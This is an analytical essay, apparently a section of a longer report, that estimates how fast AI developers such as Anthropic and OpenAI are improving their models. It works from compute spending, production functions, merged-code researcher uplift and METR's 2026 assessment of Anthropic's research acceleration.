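In October 2026 Anthropic published the financial documents that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. It reported a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These figures are more reliable than press reports of leaked accounts because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors. But they cover both research and serving customers, so they give only an upper bound on research spending.

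Revenue narrows the possibilities a little. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion on its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, which is more than the entire compute expense. Serving must therefore have cost less per dollar of revenue than in 2025, unless Anthropic recorded some of the cost under another heading.

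The estimate depends heavily on how much cheaper serving is. If serving took 40 cents of each dollar, it cost $6.5 billion and left $2.4 billion for research. At 20 cents, it cost $3.3 billion and left $5.7 billion. (Both rates are invented.) So even when the total for all compute is exact, estimates of research spending can differ by more than a factor of two.

The largest figure in the documents is for future spending. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, only $69.8 billion of that, or 8%, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. About half falls due before 2031, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agreements in the first version of the filing start between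 2026 and 2031, and that some last 20 years.

Anthropic can't run experiments today on compute it has only committed to buy. Its third-quarter expense amounts to about $39 billion a year, and the $895 billion in commitments is about 23 times that. Treating the commitments as present capacity would repeat the error of counting North Korea's unfinished reactors. They show that Anthropic expects to grow, since the $69.8 billion due within a year is well above what it now spends.

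Even a signed contract's yearly value can overstate how much computing power a developer has in a given year. In late 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing power through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI inferred from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at a rate of at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of that average, because CoreWeave was still bringing the capacity into service.

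### The share that trains released models

The *final training run* produces a model for release. Developers also use research compute to test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three developers' research spending went to final training runs.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share in final runs |
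|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To get the Chinese figures, they estimated how much computation each released model required, divided it by the chips' likely working speed, and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price. They included models released up to three months after each spending period because developers pay for the work before release.

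A company that follows the leaders can copy methods that already work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research money on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits this pattern. Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although this is too low because the calculation still counts the research that went into them. Three companies are too few for the differences to prove much, but all three spent most of their research money on something other than final runs.

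Final training runs account for a larger share of calculations than of spending because they keep chips busier than experiments do. If final runs took 10% of the spending and ran at 30% of the chips' rated speed, while experiments took the rest and ran at 15%, final runs would account for 18% of the calculations.

OpenAI's 9.6% also predates most of its present fleet, which grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. A tenth of the year's spending could pay for every research chip for five weeks, or for a third of them for about three and a half months, so it doesn't show what share of the chips was training a final model at any given time. An analyst who sees a large new cluster therefore can't tell how big the next model's training run will be. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train advanced models on it, but the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 chips, and it never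 released the model.

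## Turning research compute, staff and code into research speed

*Research speed* is the rate at which an AI developer's models improve, relative to a stated earlier period. An outsider can't determine it just by counting the developer's research chips. To estimate it from inputs, an analyst has to assume how compute and labour combine, and how much AI tools add to the labour. The public evidence on AI tools is mostly staff surveys and counts of lines of code.

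### Production functions

A *production function* is a formula that calculates an amount of output from amounts of inputs. A bread recipe, for example, gives the number of loaves for any amount of flour and water. For AI research, the inputs are labour and compute, but nobody knows the formula.

Suppose that AI tools quadruple a research team's effective labour while its compute stays the same. Labour and compute mattered equally at the start, and each is measured as a multiple of its starting level.

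If the two inputs are *strict complements*, the scarcer one sets the pace:

output = the smaller of labour and compute

Output stays at 1, because every idea still has to wait for an experiment. Production stages in series work the same way.

If the inputs multiply, economists call the formula *Cobb-Douglas*:

output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, output is 4^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2. An input's exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%.

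The general form includes both of these as special cases:

output = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 they can't replace each other at all, and σ = 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6.

| Elasticity | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Both × 4 |
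|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | 4 |

The choice of formula makes no difference when both inputs grow together, a modest difference when labour is somewhat ahead, and a very large difference when labour is far ahead. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the output.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

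Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merged code is code accepted into a team's shared files. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR used this figure to estimate *researcher uplift*, or how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.

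The definition matters because people use "productivity" for several different things. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calls uplift in this sense *serial labour acceleration*. He imagines offering a company a trade: its staff lose all AI help but work X hours for every hour they work now, without tiring. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent. Having X times as many staff is worth much less, since people duplicate one another's work. Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI gives too high a figure, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

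Kwa divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumes that coding took half the time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. With Cobb-Douglas the calculation is one line:

uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

Uplift depends surprisingly little on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17%. For them to produce 8 times the code in a third of the time, AI must have made coding 23 times faster. They also have more time for everything else, and uplift is 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time coding. For the same increase in code, AI needs to have made coding only 4.8 times faster, and uplift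 is 2.91.

So a low elasticity makes the extra code less valuable but implies a bigger speedup and more time for other work, and these effects nearly cancel. Kwa shows where they do so exactly:

change in ln(uplift) ≈ 0.25 × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

M is the factor by which merged code increased. The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's 8. At other values of M, the result depends more on the elasticity. If staff had merged 30 times as much code, the same method would give an uplift of 3.5 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 with an elasticity of 2.

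The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and he writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift is 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

Kwa's method also rules out strict complements. If other work had been a hard limit, researchers who divided their time sensibly could not have produced more than twice as much code. But someone confident that the elasticity is low could instead conclude from the same numbers that staff are writing a lot of code that doesn't help.

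### What the extra code is worth

Kwa discusses three ways in which 8 times the code could overstate the gain. The first is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten software developers each did some tasks with AI and some without. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives a similar ratio for one coding agent, OpenHands. Its typical saved change added 52 lines, compared with 28 for humans, though the bigger changes may also have done more.

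Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code and an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that the true correction is much larger than two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level, and later to 8 times. Kwa thinks newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later rise should be real. He concedes that code could also bloat because researchers no longer have time to read it.

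The second problem is that some AI-written code has little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and a sensible researcher chooses to do it, the result should be worth at least 1/25 as much as the same amount of hand-written core code. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, and got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers this to 1.8 to 2.1.

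The third problem is that the floor depends on researchers dividing their time so as to get the most research done, which every version of the calculation assumes. They may instead write more code because coding with AI is fun. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In the METR trial, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks it is probably above 2. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepted that an uplift of 2 was plausible but objected to drawing so much from a single measure. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 times, and "then the argument falls apart". Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worried that much of the increase might have come from staff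 building products, in which case research would have sped up by less.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| All code counts, coding was half the job | 2.8 |
| Coding was 30% of the job | 1.9 |
| Coding was 70% of the job | 4.3 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.1 |
| Rush's corrections | 1.6 |
| AI also speeds up other work by 1.3 times | 3.2 |

Rush's objection is a strong one, because small and plausible corrections are enough to take the uplift below 2.

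The best evidence on how much extra code turns into finished work comes from outside the AI developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier, and added up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

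| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Wordy code could explain much of the first drop, from lines to files, but it can't easily explain the fall from commits to releases, because a commit counts once however long it is. Demirer and his colleagues attribute the pattern to human work, such as review, that AI has not sped up as much. A model fitted to the autocomplete results gives an elasticity of 0.25 between each stage's input and the human effort it needs, which makes the two close to strict complements. App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise.

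If research at Anthropic rose as weakly with lines of code as releases did, 8 times the code would mean only 1.2 times the research. That is probably too low. A count of releases ignores how much each one contains, the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, and a researcher's code can be useful even if it is never released. The bottleneck is also moving, because agents that work alone are already taking over some of the later stages. They raised commits by 34% and pull requests, which come later, by 72%.

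Published science is a weaker check because AI developers keep much of their research private. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of papers had grown sharply in AI but only slightly faster than before in most other fields, and that papers did not contain more results.

### From uplift to research speed

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Greenblatt combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

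research speed = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 multiplies research speed by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the speed takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Greenblatt estimated the exponents by judgment, not measurement, and considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible.

| Labour exponent | Speed at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double speed |
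|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

These figures assume that all improvement in models comes from research. Greenblatt thinks about a third of it comes from using more compute in training runs, and speeding up researchers doesn't change that part. If so, an uplift of 2.83 makes models improve 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the rate requires an uplift of about 5.3.

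Anthropic's view was far more conservative. In April 2026 it reported that staff using its model Mythos Preview estimated their productivity uplift at about 4 times, and that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40. In Greenblatt's formula, this implies a labour exponent of only about 0.25. Greenblatt doubted both of Anthropic's numbers. His low-confidence guess for the uplift at the time was 1.55, which gives a research speed of about 1.3.

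The exponents can be estimated from companies' accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that holds for research in general, the labour exponent is about 0.33 and Kwa's uplift gives a research speed of 1.4. Developers could settle much of the uncertainty about the exponents by publishing how they divide their research budgets.

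A test of AI agents also suggests that compute is expensive relative to labour. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. But METR thinks its setup wasted compute, and an agent's time costs much less than a researcher's, so compute would be a smaller share of a human team's costs.

### Can labour replace compute?

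Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have used much more compute per employee as a result.

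The first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second model counts experiments instead of compute. As the leading models grew, a full-scale experiment needed more compute, so its price rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour strict complements.

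Both models use the same rough data. Headcounts include all staff, and some wage figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. This suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define training differently.

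An error in the ratio would do little harm if the ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could invalidate the second model, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this. The first model is fragile too, since pricing compute differently lowered its elasticity to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

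*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and research effort have historically grown together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the progress. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. The paper also lists ways around a shortage of compute, such as learning more from small experiments.

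The elasticity matters most for whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such acceleration would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025. Even if Anthropic's fourfold gain were real and had all come in that period, it would amount to about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

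That is only partly reassuring. The 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. The paper also cites an estimate that they cut it to a tenth, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% is also an average, and according to the paper, the recent gains per point are probably larger than the earlier ones.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI could do half the tasks at unlimited speed, research effort would rise at most sixfold under his formula, because people would move to the remaining tasks. With strict complements, the limit would be twofold. AI research accelerated by itself in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability. His model also leaves out any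 shortage of compute for experiments, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raised.

### From chips to speed

An outsider estimating research speed from a chip count also has to decide whether ideas are getting harder to find, which Greenblatt's formula ignores. By the estimates in the previous section, OpenAI's research chips roughly tripled in 2025, which the formula would convert into a 1.6-fold speedup (3^0.45). But the leading developers' chips and staff have been growing two- or threefold a year for some time, while algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate. This suggests that most of the growth in inputs is needed to maintain the same pace.

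Suppose a developer's research chips and staff have grown just fast enough to keep research speed constant without AI tools, and that AI tools add an uplift of 2.5. With Greenblatt's exponents, research speed rises by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Research speed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| Uplift is 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 |
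| Uplift is 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 |
| Labour exponent is 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Labour exponent is 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Labour and compute are strict complements | 1.0 |
| Research share of chips falls from 74% to 50%, as at OpenAI | 1.4 |
| A third of improvement comes from larger training runs | 1.4 |
| Ideas are no harder to find, and research chips have tripled | 2.7 |

Changing the assumed uplift and labour exponent together widens the range of speeds. An uplift of 1.55 with an exponent of 0.3 gives a speed of 1.1, while an uplift of 4 with an exponent of 0.7 gives 2.6.

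Errors in counting chips have a fairly small effect on the estimated research speed. If an analyst overestimates the number of chips by the same proportion in both years, the error cancels. If the analyst overestimates the growth in chips by 30%, the estimated speed is about 12% too high. The choice of uplift has a larger effect, and the right value cannot be determined from satellite images. Choosing 4 instead of 1.55 raises the estimated speed by almost 70%.

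## Checking the estimate against AI developers' measured progress

An estimate built from an AI developer's chips, staff and code can put its research speed anywhere from unchanged to nearly three times the earlier rate, depending on the assumptions. The abilities of the developer's models are evidence of its output and can narrow this range. Outsiders can test only released models, but in 2026 METR also saw Anthropic's internal test scores and found faster progress than most input-based estimates had suggested.

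### Do developers with more chips have better models?

If compute largely determined progress, the developers with the most chips should have the best models. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of total compute at the end of 2025 with how each developer's best released model ranked on combined test scores at the time. (The xAI figure is what remains of its joint total with OpenAI and Anthropic.)

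| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | Best released model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.2, in the leading group |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3 Pro, in the leading group |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5, in the leading group |
| Meta | 1.00 | Llama 4, far behind |
| xAI | about 0.6 | Grok 4, a little behind the leaders |

The three developers with the most compute had the three strongest models, but with only five developers, this would happen by chance one time in ten. Meta had well over 1.5 times xAI's compute but much weaker models. Its new AI laboratory started only in mid-2025 and had not yet released a large model, so most of those chips could not yet have produced measurable results. The compute ranking is also uncertain, because Anthropic's range (0.84 to 1.72 million) overlaps with those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta.

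The ranking also compares levels, but research speed is a rate, so a better test would compare growth in compute with growth in ability. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year. If Anthropic's models also improved faster than OpenAI's, compute might be driving progress, but progress might equally be driving compute, because a company with better models gains customers and can afford more chips.

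### DeepSeek's missing chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, seemed to produce far more than its chips allowed. In December 2024 it released its V3 model and reported that the final training run had used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China as a version of the H100 with slower connections. The run took about 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Many commentators concluded that DeepSeek had caught up with the leaders for under $6 million.

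DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 10% to 23% of research compute spending at three other developers. At those shares, DeepSeek's run would imply $24 million to $56 million in total research compute spending.

DeepSeek's total number of chips is disputed. The company had described a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Analysts at SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but they counted a mix that included the weaker versions Nvidia sold in China. DeepSeek did not confirm either figure.

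The dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had is also about how efficient its engineers were. They must have been extraordinarily good if they had only a few thousand chips, but need only have been very good if they had 50,000. They certainly saved some compute, since V3 uses only about 6% of its parameters for each piece of text it processes, and they could learn from methods that other developers had already tried. An analyst who took 2,048 chips as DeepSeek's capacity would have set the upper bound on its output too low, as American analysts did for Soviet output when they left out the graphite reactor.

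### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses evidence from inside a developer. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

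METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests, some much harder than others. The usual solution is to estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, with a formula such as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Under this formula, going from 97% to 98% takes about the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, so a few errors in an easy test's answer key can distort the estimate. METR warned that Anthropic's tests were increasingly close to their ceiling.

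On this index, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

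The choice of method affects the estimate more than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, but it did not choose between these explanations.

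The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. Epoch AI's study of whether progress had sped up found that models trained to reason at length improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but found no acceleration on a fourth. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so 11 months of METR's 19-month baseline came before it and 8 after. If Anthropic's progress became 2.5 times faster at that point, the baseline would average 1.63 times the original rate. The latest year, at 1.9 times the baseline, would then be 3.1 times the original rate, but only about 1.24 times as fast as progress with the reasoning models of 2025. This calculation ignores a one-off jump that Epoch AI also found, which would raise the figure. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high.

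Released models alone gave a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had been steady except for a single jump with Mythos. Anthropic's recently published estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR counted newer internal models. Analysts who rely on releases will see a change late, much as Allied analysts saw a German tank only after it reached the front.

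The result surprised some careful forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, he underestimated what the inputs would produce, which is the opposite of the usual mistake.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase would be 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that this could change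 soon.

Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The CIA had the same problem when it lowered its bomber figures without naming the U-2, and some members of Congress suspected its motives. METR's readers also have slight reason to question its motives. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

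Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through. METR was going to examine how the company divided its compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe, but had not reached a conclusion when the check ended.

That omission matters because *training compute*, the computation used to make a model, is only part of a developer's research compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments. Even if METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, experiment compute could still have grown much faster than before.

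Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this probably happened. He uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, the company has three times as many ideas to test, and an extra chip for experiments becomes 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as valuable. The company should keep adding chips until the value of one more falls back to its cost. If the cost per chip stays the same, that happens when experiment compute also triples. Research speed then rises by a factor of 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3, with 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) coming from labour and 45% from compute.

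Applying this to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra compute, leaving 20% for other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives these figures. A lower labour exponent of 0.33, the share of development costs that an earlier estimate assigned to researchers' pay, would reduce AI's share to 26%.

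Tadepalli inferred Anthropic's experiment compute from what a sensible company would have done, rather than measuring it. American agencies once used the same approach to estimate how many bombers the Soviet Union needed. He concedes that chips may become more expensive as the company needs more, since it must buy them in a tight market or take them from customers. For AI to account for 80% of the combined effect of labour and compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled. With a tenfold uplift, Anthropic would then have doubled its experiment compute instead of raising it tenfold. He considers such a small increase implausible a full year into the acceleration.

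Anthropic's accounts offer some support. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. That is growth of around 70% a quarter, up from roughly 35% a quarter over the previous year. But the money also paid for serving customers, and short-term contracts raised the price of the extra chips. The timing also fits only partly, because Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in late 2025, before its spending growth sped up.

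Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Anthropic might never have bought the extra chips if AI had not given its researchers more ideas to test, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the chips' effect. Someone considering a legal limit on experiment compute would instead need Tadepalli's division between compute and labour. If both had tripled, freezing compute would have cut research speed from 3 times its starting level to 1.8 times.

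### From doubled progress back to labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reverses the usual calculation, starting from doubled progress and asking how much faster researchers must be working to explain it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute and on how well its algorithms use that compute. Only the algorithms improve faster when researchers do. If algorithms normally supply a share s of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the necessary speedup x in algorithmic progress satisfies:

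s × x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

x is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is one half. Cotra gives about the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If experiment compute has only followed its old trend, researcher uplift must be the square of the research speedup, which gives 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to compensate. The uplift therefore has to keep rising to hold the new pace, and she suggests it may now be about 10. She uses "uplift" in the same sense as Kwa.

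Kwa's central estimates from Anthropic's merged code were only 2.5 to 2.8. Squaring exaggerates the gap by turning a modest disagreement about speed into a large one about labour. Under Cotra's assumptions, Kwa's uplift would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.45 times as fast. METR's measured rate comes to 1.7 if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase.

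| Assumptions | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Cotra's first calculation | 4–9 |
| The same, allowing for harder ideas | about 10 |
| Measured speed of 1.9, 80% of the increase due to AI | 4.3–6.0 |
| Measured speed of 1.4, 80% of the increase due to AI | 2.2–2.7 |
| Cotra's speedup with a labour exponent of 0.55 | 3.5–7.4 |
| Cotra's speedup with a labour exponent of 0.3 | 10–39 |
| Experiment compute rises in step with uplift | 2–3 |

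The estimates agree in two rows. Kwa's uplift is enough to explain the 1.4 from all developers' models, if that is the better measure. It is also enough if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute rose as fast as researchers' productivity, because research speed then rises one for one with uplift, so nothing needs to be squared.

### How much of the gap is real

Dates account for some of the difference. Kwa's figure for code covers April to June 2026, while Cotra was estimating the uplift in the autumn, when Anthropic's staff had newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much a newer model can add. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, two Anthropic models released about four months apart. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4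 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

Multiplying Kwa's estimate by 1.8 gives 4.5 to 5, within Cotra's first range. This is probably too high. In the spring, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class as Fable 5, so the code count included part of this gain. Making a script run faster is also a well-defined task with a measurable result, unlike much research.

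The dates create a second problem, though. METR measured average progress over the year starting in October 2025, when the code count was much lower. In late 2025 Anthropic's staff merged 2.5 times as much code as before, which is an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Newer models in October 2026 can't explain fast progress ten months earlier. If METR is right that other factors helped in late 2025, they would explain some of that progress.

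Kwa's method may also miss some of what AI now does, because his basic calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. With 8 times the code, an uplift of 4 would require twice as much of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. An uplift of 10 would require 12.5 times as much, or more than six times as much if merged code had doubled again by October. Other work could plausibly have doubled, but it is difficult to see how thinking and discussion could have become six or twelve times faster while people still did most of them.

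Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally reported for themselves. These reports are weak support for her estimate. In a review published in May, METR criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and for counting a missing answer as a no. METR also noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions, and developers in its own trial had believed AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April and 12 in the autumn, so the direction of change may be more informative than either number.

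An uplift of 3 to 5 by October seems the best guess. Under Cotra's formula, an uplift of 4 together with experiment compute 1.4 to 2 times above its old trend would produce the measured 1.9. Both values are ordinary, and neither Kwa's nor METR's figure has to be badly wrong.

### More experiments, but also more compute

It is also hard to separate AI's contribution from that of chips in OpenAI's reports on its own research. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year and reached a record in August. OpenAI linked the rise to growing use of Codex, its coding agent, but added that its available compute had also grown significantly.

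A count of experiments can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of more compute. If researchers run twice as many experiments with twice the compute, AI may have helped them design and launch the extra ones, or they may already have had good ideas that they lacked the chips to test. If compute had stayed flat, the increase would be stronger evidence that AI helped, though the experiments might have become smaller. The estimator needs to know how many experiments the company runs per unit of compute, how large they are and how much each improves a model.

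OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), has a section on outputs that covers lines of code, experiments and a capability index. Only the capability index measures the output that matters for research speed. Code and experiments are intermediate products, as components were for the V-1.

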